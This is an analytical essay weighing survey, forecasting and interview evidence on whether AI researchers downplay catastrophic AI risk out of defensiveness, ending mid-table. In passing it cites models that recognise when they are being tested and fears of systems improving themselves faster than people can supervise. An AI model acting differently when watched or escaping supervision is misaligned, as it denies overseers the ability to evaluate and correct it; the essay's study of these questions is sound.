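Testing whether the arguments persuade requires giving them to people who didn't choose to read them. Field did this on a small scale by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts and asking for their opinions before and after reading it. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction.

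Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and different texts produced similar responses. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. A brief excerpt is also limited exposure to an argument that fills whole books. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptical researchers would change their minds after reading a page or two.

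Field suggests that people may be defensive and may also find it hard to update their beliefs. But opinions can stay stable without defensiveness, because a researcher who has already heard the argument, or who finds an excerpt poorly reasoned, has no reason to change their mind. Some participants gave specific objections. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a trend, and pointed out that if Moore's law continued for long enough, transistors would become smaller than the laws of physics allow. This objection may be wrong about AI, but it is about the evidence, and someone with no stake could also make it.

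In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts and based his nine statements on them. The objections included the claims that general AI is too far away and that people can simply switch it off. At least some researchers objected even after Gates had explained the arguments to them, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason for their scepticism.

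The interviews are less useful for measuring how persuasive the arguments are. Some interviewees may have softened their objections out of politeness, and others may have defended theirs more firmly because they felt challenged. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the arguments changed their views. Gates also reported that machine learning researchers prefer technical writing by their peers to philosophical writing. That preference may be a reasonable standard of evidence, or a convenient reason to avoid an argument about systems that don't exist yet. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning is consistent with either, because motivated people need reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer.

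The public discussion at Harvard did change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the March 2026 event opened with a talk of about 13 minutes by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the arguments with the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin for another 35 minutes and took questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

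| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most after the talk, as expected if the arguments persuade newcomers. If so, people who already knew the arguments should have started with higher estimates, but familiarity and perceived risk were not significantly correlated before the talk. Afterwards, less familiar people were more worried, which is the opposite of what Field found among researchers.

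Self-selection may explain this. Almost everyone who attends an evening talk about human extinction takes the idea seriously, whether they have read about it or not. The unfamiliar and unworried people who would produce Field's correlation mostly stayed at home. A persuasive talk may also raise people's estimates temporarily, and Soares and Kestin surveyed people only straight after the event.

The study has other weaknesses as evidence about the effect of arguments. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, although Kestin raised counterarguments during the discussion. There was no control group, and people who had just heard the talk may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when people who had learned a lot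 might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. That would exaggerate the link between low familiarity and changing one's mind.

The audience also makes this a poor test of defensiveness. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. Another 23 worked in scientific fields outside academia, but respondents weren't asked whether their careers depended on AI. Stronger evidence of defensiveness would be machine learning researchers resisting a talk that persuaded equally uninformed people whose careers didn't depend on AI. Field's readers barely changed their views while some of Soares's listeners changed theirs a lot, but the difference may not be due to the audience, because the arguments also differed in length and only Soares's listeners had a speaker.

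The second explanation, that worried people seek out the arguments, is certainly true of some people. The safety researchers in Field's sample had joined a fellowship on AI risk, and the leaders at the summit had built careers around it. Grace and colleagues caution that, in their own results too, people may think a lot about the subject because it worries them. Nobody has measured how worried ordinary researchers were before they started reading, so the gap between 9% and 5% could come entirely from interest, entirely from persuasion, or from both.

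Avoidance has the least direct evidence. If researchers were avoiding the arguments, those with more at stake would know less about them than colleagues with the same training and opportunities, but none of these surveys measured stakes in enough detail to check. In Field's survey, 24 of the 111 participants stopped before the final third, which came after the reading. This might suggest avoidance if they had been unusually dismissive in their earlier answers, but Field does not report whether they were, and people abandon surveys for many other reasons.

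If avoidance does happen, it makes defensiveness harder to detect. A fair test matches researchers on how well they know the arguments. But if a threatened researcher avoids reading them, defensiveness has already reduced his knowledge before anyone measures it. Matching him with an equally uninformed colleague would then hide the effect. Without matching, differences in exposure would confound the comparison.

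Reading the arguments doesn't rule out avoidance either. A 2019 survey of familiarity would have counted Bengio as well informed, although he was still avoiding the issue.

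## Academics, industry researchers and forecasters outside the field

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry researchers and academics both gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The defensiveness hypothesis predicts a lower figure in industry, so this result counts against it. But two groups with the same median can still differ a good deal, and working in industry is a crude measure of how much someone has to lose.

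### The 2023 comparison

Grace and colleagues also compared the two groups' answers to the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence. These are the median answers.

| Outcome for humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
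| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes but no less worried about bad ones. Wishful thinking could explain the extra hope, but so could selection, because people who expect AI to go well have more reason to join a company that builds it. Region may also matter. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave the two good outcomes median probabilities of 15% and 30%, close to the industry figures. The published comparison doesn't adjust for where people studied.

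The gap between 12.75% and 10% is also less reliable than it looks. Hardly anyone would answer 12.75%, so the industry median is probably the midpoint between two answers, such as 10.5% and 15%. A few different answers could have moved it to 10% or 15%.

### What equal medians can hide

A median depends only on the middle of a group. On the extinction question, the median for all respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The lower half of the answers can't average more than 5%, so the upper half must average at least 27.4%. Industry and academia could have the same median even if one had a much larger share of these high answers.

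Round-number answers make this worse. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about 20% gave an answer of at least 5% but below 10%, and most of them presumably typed exactly 5%. A group's median stays at 5% as long as its middle respondent is one of those who typed 5%. The following figures are invented, but they match the published totals if 30% of respondents work in industry.

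| Answer | Industry | Academia | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 49% | 39% | 42% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% or more | 31% | 41% | 38% |

Academics and industry researchers both have a median estimate of 5%, but the share of people with low estimates is ten percentage points higher in industry, and the share with high estimates is ten points lower. These differences would be about as large as the gap between researchers with 20 years in their field and the whole sample.

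The share of each group that puts the risk below 1% would be the most useful statistic for testing defensiveness, because the strong form of the hypothesis is about people who put the risk near zero. The mean would show this poorly, since it barely changes when one person's estimate moves from 1% to 0.01%. The shares giving at least 10% and at least 25% would show differences among worried researchers. One could also summarise the whole comparison with the probability that a randomly chosen industry respondent gives a lower estimate than a randomly chosen academic. That probability is 50% if the groups don't differ, counting ties as half.

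Grace and colleagues published none of these statistics by employer and don't give the sizes of the two groups. They looked up the employers of only 369 respondents when they checked for nonresponse bias. If the comparison covers only those people, and 30% of them worked in industry, the difference between the two shares would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so a ten-point gap might not have shown up even in the right statistic.

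### Other surveys that compare employers

AI Impacts does not break down its headline results for 2024 by employer. For the University College London survey, Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry was "consistent" between academia and industry, but she gives no separate figures. The overall share was 3.4% of 3,718 answers, or about 126 people. If a fifth of the sample worked in industry, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.5 points between the two groups, nearly half the overall share.

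Karanam read the answers and sorted them by topic, largely on her own. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI, which all attribute the problem to users. She notes that this fits recent calls from technology optimists to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. A defensive profession might well prefer to worry about users, because their mistakes don't reflect on its own work, but misuse is also the easiest harm to see today. The pattern would be evidence of defensiveness only if industry researchers blamed users more than academics did, and the survey team hasn't published that comparison.

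Field reports each group's average agreement with his statements on a scale from 1 to 5. His industry averages are all consistent with a group of 14 people, and his academic averages with a group of 55.

| Statement | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 |
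| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were more dismissive than academics on the first three statements, as the defensiveness hypothesis predicts, but less dismissive on the last three. They were less inclined to call safety work a waste of time, even though any delay would hurt their employers. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The 0.30 gap on whether risks are overstated, for example, has a standard error of about 0.36. Field's results therefore don't show whether there is a real gap in either direction.

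Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. In their own survey, which also included industry, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The questions differ, but professors as a group don't seem especially pessimistic.

### Changes over time

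The money at stake in AI has grown, so comparing surveys from different years gives another rough test of whether financial stakes lower risk estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which about 20% of the 2,652 invited authors answered, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The AI Impacts median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If growing stakes had pushed estimates down, the 2019 figure should have been higher than those from 2022 and 2023, but it was lower.

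Researchers' concern about AI has not followed the growth of the industry in any simple way. It fell between 2022 and 2023, as defensiveness would predict, while ChatGPT made AI careers far more lucrative. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, and researchers who were reassuring themselves about their work are unlikely to have become less hopeful about its benefits. A larger share of participants also finished the survey in 2023 (95%, up from 73%), so the sample may have kept more respondents with no strong feelings about the subject. By the December 2024 round, when still more money depended on AI, concern had risen again by a few points.

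### Why "industry" is a poor measure of stake

One option in Field's questionnaire, "Industry engineer or researcher in AI/ML/related field", covers both an engineer who maintains a supermarket's demand forecasts and a scientist who trains OpenAI's largest language models. If both accepted the arguments about superintelligence, only the scientist would have to wonder whether their own job should exist.

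Academics often depend on companies. Many have company grants, part-time company posts or shares in firms they helped to found, and many doctoral students hope to work for a company. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google while he was a professor at the University of Toronto, and Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta while he was a professor at New York University. A survey that records only one employer per person misses these overlaps. Self-image is even less tied to employer than financial interest is, since a professor who invented a widely used method may be more attached to it than the company staff who apply it.

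Mixing people in this way shrinks any effect of stake:

gap between employers = gap due to stake × (share of industry with a high stake − share of academia with a high stake)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that having a lot to lose lowers the share of people who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If 40% of industry respondents and 20% of academics have that much to lose, the two groups would differ by only 4 points (20 × 0.2). None of the surveys that compare employers could reliably detect a gap that small. A large gap between employers, like the one among toxicologists, would have been impressive because each group mixes people who have a lot to lose with people who don't, which shrinks the gap.

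Nonresponse could also hide a gap, since industry researchers were less likely than academics to answer the AI Impacts survey. The equal medians are therefore only mild evidence against defensiveness. Because the measure is so blunt, the probability of finding no gap under defensiveness in the earlier made-up example should be perhaps 0.45 instead of 0.2. The probability under the rival explanations is 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and the probability of defensiveness falls only from 50% to 43%.

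### People with no career in AI

Comparing researchers with outsiders avoids some of these problems. People who have never worked in AI would not lose a salary or a life's work by accepting that it could be catastrophic. If researchers give low estimates of the risk mainly because they have too much to lose, we would expect well-informed outsiders to give higher ones.

In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and subject experts estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

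| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

There were 88 superforecasters, 15 general experts on existential risk and 59 experts in the other two groups together. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts' interval is so wide that the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

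The superforecasters had no AI careers to lose and still put the risk near zero, which counts against the strong form of the defensiveness hypothesis. They must have had some other reason, such as doubt that AI will progress that far this century or a general rule that predictions of doom rarely come true. AI researchers could have the same reasons, so career interests aren't needed to explain a researcher's low estimate.

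Researchers' low estimates could still be motivated even though superforecasters also give low ones, because two people can reach the same number in different ways. A superforecaster may say 0.4% after considering how rarely species like ours die out, while a researcher may say it to avoid an unpleasant thought. The hypothesis is about what that researcher would say if they had less at stake. Superforecasters' estimates would show this only if the two groups were otherwise similar, and they clearly differ in knowledge and habits of thought.

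### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including people from industry and academia, who make forecasts every month. The panel's ninth survey, which also included superforecasters and members of the public, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

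The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes forecasts of whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming that such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that it would come by 2035.

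In 2026, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a disaster of this size, whereas in 2022 they were far less worried than experts about extinction. The change of question probably explains most of the difference. An AI error that shuts down a power grid for a week could easily cost $100 billion, and a forecaster could expect one and still think extinction almost impossible. So the 2026 result doesn't show that superforecasters have raised their estimates of extinction risk.

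Knowledge of AI explains the order of these figures better than defensiveness does, since the public has no AI career to protect and gave by far the lowest figure. The difference between 62% and 70% would, on its own, fit defensiveness, because the people who work on AI were less worried than well-informed people who don't. But the difference is small, the experts on the panel don't all build AI, and the institute's summary doesn't separate them by employer.

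The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. This is less severe than extinction and excludes permanent disempowerment without mass death. The summary gives the experts' median probabilities for two scenarios.

| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
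| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The same experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high when they assumed faster progress. Two researchers who honestly disagree about the speed of progress could therefore give estimates as far apart as 2% and 10% without either being defensive. The median expert also attributed about 30% of all risk of a global catastrophe to AI in the slow scenario and about 67% in the rapid one.

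A single overall estimate depends on how likely each scenario is. The experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled the rapid scenario. The panel's first report seemed to present this figure as the chance of rapid progress, which is a different thing. After critics pointed this out, the institute restored the original wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. The experts' overall estimate for 2100 therefore probably lies between 2% and 10%, and it would be unwise to state it more precisely.

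### Objections to the comparison with outsiders

Defenders of the defensiveness hypothesis can reply that superforecasters gave low estimates because they knew less about AI. The hypothesis compares people with the same grasp of the arguments, and few superforecasters have trained a neural network. The objection is reasonable, but it is weakened by the fact that tournament participants spent time exchanging arguments with experts. By 2026 superforecasters' views on major AI accidents were also close to those of experts. And if ignorance explains outsiders' low estimates, it could also explain those of some researchers, since many of Field's respondents hardly knew the vocabulary of AI safety, and this would support the exposure explanation.

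Another objection is that the tournament drew its AI experts partly from people who were already concerned about existential risk. Their 3% may therefore be too high to represent the field, and the contrast with superforecasters would partly reflect selection. However, the AI Impacts survey recruited through publication lists and still found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. That question covers more outcomes than the tournament's, so the figures can't be compared directly, but published AI researchers don't give estimates far below those of the superforecasters. Even if the two groups gave the same estimate, the superforecasters would still be people without a stake who give low numbers.

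Part of the difference may come from how people handle small probabilities. Superforecasters are used to distinguishing 0.4% from 4%, whereas a researcher who considers extinction very unlikely may type 1% or 5%. Karger and colleagues' experiment with college graduates showed that a few examples of rare events can lower such answers considerably. If the researchers' figures are inflated in this way, the two groups' real opinions are closer together than their medians.

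Outsiders can also be biased. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within months or a few years, where it is usually right to predict that little will change. That habit works for elections and wars but may fail for a technology with no precedent. Superforecasters also see themselves as calm people who don't fall for alarming stories, and predicting extinction could damage that self-image. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score their forecasts. The 15 general experts on existential risk had the opposite interest, because their work matters more if the risk is high, and they gave the highest estimate in the tournament.

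The experts on nuclear and biological risks may be the most informative outsiders. They study disasters, so they are less likely than most people to dismiss one because it sounds extreme. Their careers also don't depend on AI being safe, though they may have some interest in ranking it below the dangers they work on. Their median estimate of 2% is close to the AI experts' 3%, well within the uncertainty of both figures. If a wish to protect their careers had greatly lowered the AI experts' estimates, we would expect these outsiders to be noticeably more worried than the AI experts.

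## Researchers at the frontier laboratories

The simple defensiveness hypothesis predicts that employees of frontier laboratories dismiss catastrophic AI risk more than anyone else. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of them. The available evidence is two sets of interviews, a 2021 survey of safety specialists, and many statements by individuals. Most of the frontier researchers in this evidence take the risk seriously, which counts against the simple hypothesis. But nearly all of them either chose to speak out or were invited because of their contacts or interests, so they may not be typical.

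### Interviews and an early survey

The 25 interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger held in August and September 2025 are the closest thing to a comparison of frontier and academic researchers. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed included seven research scientists at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. Seven of the 25 had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight had taken part in relevant workshops at machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts, some of them from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

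The interviews covered AI that automates AI research and whether it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors at an increasing pace. Most participants thought such automation carried serious risks, and those who expressed little concern were largely academics. Researchers at frontier laboratories mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles, and one doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas.

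All the participants at frontier companies said their colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI. One said the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. People avoiding a threatening thought would be unlikely to do this. Many of the academics had also written or spoken about closely related subjects, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for their scepticism than it was in Field's earlier survey.

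The comparison is still fragile, with seven people on one side and nine on the other. Participants had agreed to spend up to an hour on the subject, which a dismissive company researcher might not do. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for their charts, and Field worked out the interview themes alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have classified people the same way. They also asked how automated research compared with other AI risks but not how likely a catastrophe was, so a participant could call it the worst of the AI risks and still think all of them are small.

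In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published a second set of interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

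Palisade acknowledges that it recruited people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that its sample overrepresents safety teams. It had recorded 22 interviews but published only 12. The only participant from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company. The interviews show that some people who work at frontier laboratories think the risk is high, but they can't show how many do.

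An older survey includes a few employees of frontier laboratories. In May 2021, before ChatGPT, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

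| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | 45% | 35% |
| All 44 | 40% | 30% |

OpenAI's respondents were much less worried than MIRI's, as one would expect if they were being defensive, but few organisations have staff as pessimistic as MIRI's. The median for OpenAI's respondents was the same as for everyone outside MIRI who named an employer. In another survey at about the same time, which did not go to OpenAI or DeepMind, 75 people working on AI safety and governance gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. OpenAI's respondents were therefore not obviously less worried than specialists with no AI company to protect.

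The two surveys are hard to compare. Bensinger's wording could cover a wonderful future that falls far short of an even better one, while nearly half the answer options in the other survey were below 10%, which may have lowered estimates. Within OpenAI, Bensinger's survey went only to staff who researched long-term AI topics, so it doesn't cover the engineers who trained OpenAI's models. The survey also went to DeepMind, but no respondent named DeepMind as an employer.

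### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he says current models pose no risk of extinction, but he fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

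Coxon's job makes him a more informative case than most, because he was making general systems more capable and did not work on safety.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes two other researchers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and that working out how to stop it had been his job. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace. Hubinger and Turner worked on safety, so their concern is much less surprising than Coxon's.

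Some people at frontier companies have sounded calmer. Yann LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction from AI for years while he led AI research at Meta. Two of the frontier researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were relaxed about parts of the argument. One expected automated research to arrive gradually and saw it as already under way. The other thought that passing a near-term threshold for automated research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

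In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international agency focused on existential risk and urged the US Senate to require licences for AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) notes that he later became more optimistic in public and told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This change fits defensiveness, since OpenAI had more to lose by then. But Altman was giving an opinion about regulation, and someone can oppose licences without thinking the risk has fallen.

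Some of the best evidence that frontier staff dismiss the risk comes from Coxon, who wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. If he is right about OpenAI, many of its staff know about the danger without taking it in, much as Bengio says he did before 2023.

### What one employee can show about the others

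A public warning is good evidence of what the speaker wants people to think he believes, but poor evidence of how many colleagues agree. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts, including people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Suppose the frontier laboratories employ 5,000 researchers, an invented figure. If 5% of them were this worried, journalists would have 250 people to choose from, and if 80% were, they would have 4,000. They could easily find nine in either case, so the list barely helps us choose between 5% and 80%.

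Employees who think the danger is exaggerated also have little reason to say so publicly. They would gain nothing by contradicting a departing colleague, and would probably look like company spokesmen. Worried employees have reasons to stay quiet too. According to AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's wealth, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Employees who signed such agreements could not have spoken freely afterwards.

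Social pressure seems to work in both directions. In a summary of an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there. A frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that staff could discuss AI risk freely at work but that academics feared losing funding if they did. Both could be correct, because a company may welcome discussion among colleagues while the wider industry mocks people who want to act on the risk. Either way, silence from most employees doesn't show that they are unconcerned.

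Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear in private. He told WIRED that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". This is first-hand testimony, and Hubinger's public agreement supports it. But worried people probably talk to other worried people, and colleagues may speak more pessimistically to someone who shares their fears. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months. His account makes it likely that a substantial number of his colleagues were afraid, but it doesn't establish what share of the staff they were.

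### How well each explanation fits

It has been easy to find frontier employees who publicly give their own work at least a 10% chance of ending in extinction, even while the company still pays them. The simple defensiveness hypothesis predicts the opposite, since it holds that a stake in AI usually leads researchers to dismiss catastrophe. A large stake therefore often fails to prevent concern. The evidence doesn't show that frontier staff are more worried than academics on average, because the interview samples are small and the public statements are self-selected.

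Selection explains part of the pattern well. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman point out in *'Gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI employees who worried about safety left to start Anthropic. A company with that history attracts worried applicants, so its staff would probably have high estimates of the risk even if working there changed nobody's opinion. Selection also fits the contrast Coxon drew between OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees of both companies see new models early and own valuable shares, so if either exposure or defensiveness explained their views, the two staffs should be about equally worried. Selection allows them to differ. Participants in the interviews also said that "deep believers" in the technology tend to leave academia for frontier companies.

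Selection explains less well why people already inside a company change their minds. One former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that staff had seen how fast the systems improved and remembered earlier objections that "just turned out to be false". Hubinger said that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon says in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that models that recognise when someone is testing them had gone from science fiction to a routine part of the work. These accounts support exposure as the explanation, although people often give evidence as the reason for a belief they already held.

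Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as promotion. Anthropic's stock vests after six months, and he left two months before any of his would have vested. He also told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Kokotajlo risked far more. People rarely give up or risk money to advertise a former employer's product. Coxon did become famous, and fame can lead to other income, but in that case he would be promoting himself rather than Anthropic.

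The promotion explanation also implies that people should sound more alarmed in public than in private, but Coxon reports that executives are more frightened in private. That would mean they are playing down their fears in public rather than exaggerating them. So far the evidence is mainly the word of one former employee, which an anonymous survey could check.

Commercial interest may still raise risk estimates without anyone exaggerating on purpose. Shares in a frontier laboratory are worth more if AI will soon transform the economy, so their owners have a motive to believe in fast progress. Sceptical participants in the interviews similarly said that the laboratories have an incentive to over-promise because they depend on investors. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw far more danger when it assumed fast progress, so wishful thinking about how capable the product will become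 could lead an employee to a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A stake in AI could therefore raise frontier employees' risk estimates, whereas the defensiveness hypothesis assumes that it lowers them.

The interviews are also consistent with honest disagreement about technology, because researchers who saw a clear path to automated research tended to be more concerned. It's hard to say how much of the difference in concern comes from motive instead.

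### Accepting the risk and building anyway

The revised defensiveness hypothesis is that frontier employees accept that AI may kill everyone, but what they would lose leads them to reject the conclusion that they or their company should stop building it. This fits the many people who state a high risk and keep working. But people who have thought about the problem honestly and believe that stopping would make things worse would behave the same way.

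Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives three reasons why the companies keep building AI. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they believe a less responsible rival would get there first if they stopped. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic rely on the third reason. They think that because no one else will act responsibly, they must do it themselves.

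This argument depends on a comparison between two probabilities. Leaving benefits aside, a company reduces the danger by continuing only if

P(catastrophe if the company continues) < P(catastrophe if it stops)

An employee might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the company continues its work and 12% if it doesn't. Continuing would then lower the risk by two percentage points, and staying at the company could be admirable. If the second figure is really 9%, the company is making a catastrophe more likely. We can learn little about this difference from public estimates such as Hubinger's, which give a single overall probability. The revised hypothesis is about the difference, which is small, uncertain and impossible to check. Wishes can easily affect such a judgement, because almost any justification for it is hard to disprove.

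The hypothesis becomes testable if its defenders say in advance what difference they expect. It predicts that, among people who give the same overall risk, current frontier employees expect stopping to raise the danger by more than former employees and outside safety researchers expect. Selection would also produce this gap, because people who accept that stopping would raise the danger are more willing to take the job. A gap would therefore be only weak support for motive, but finding none would be strong evidence against the revised hypothesis, since both motive and selection should produce one.

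Employees' opinions of rival companies offer another test of the revised hypothesis. If the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each believe their own laboratory is the most careful, at least two of the three groups are wrong in a way that makes their own work easier to defend. This would not prove that motive caused the mistake, because some of them may have joined the company that already seemed safest to them. But if staff at different laboratories largely agreed about which one was the most careful, the revised hypothesis would be much less convincing.

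Whether people drop a reason once it no longer applies is also evidence about their motives. Someone who continues only because rivals would overtake the company should support stopping if those rivals reliably agree to stop. If that person then finds a different reason to continue, motive becomes a more plausible explanation for their position. Accepting the halt would make that explanation less plausible, at least when the halt is expensive.

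Events in 2026 provide a rough version of this test. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees had signed a call for ways to slow development by 28 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training, partly in response. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. These events would be unexpected if the people with the most at stake could never accept a reason to slow down.

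The test is too easy, however, because a slowdown that binds every company harms each of them less than stopping alone. Both companies had also recently disclosed serious incidents, so pausing protected them from blame. The revised hypothesis makes its clearest prediction about stopping alone, where the employer loses most. Irving, who has worked at two of the laboratories, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Neither Amodei's appeal nor the employees' call for a slower industry commits anyone to stopping alone.

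Individual employees face the same choice when they decide whether to stay. In the Palisade interviews, Nanda said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. He was right to name a condition for quitting, but an employee who wants to stay has a motive to believe that the condition hasn't been met. He would need to say beforehand what would convince him that his work wasn't helping. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

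Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left, and Kokotajlo put his vested shares at risk, so the revised hypothesis is false if it means that nobody with a stake can accept that they should stop. It could still be true that a stake makes people less likely to accept this, because the employees who leave over it are only those for whom the stake was too small to matter. Former employees who left for unrelated reasons would be more useful evidence. If they sold their shares, found other work and still held the same opinion about whether their company should continue, that would suggest that the opinion had not depended on money.

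## What signatures on public statements show

Public statements show that some senior and frontier researchers worry about catastrophic AI risk, but not how common that worry is. Five statements since 2023 have received the most attention.

| Statement | What signatories endorsed | Signatures |
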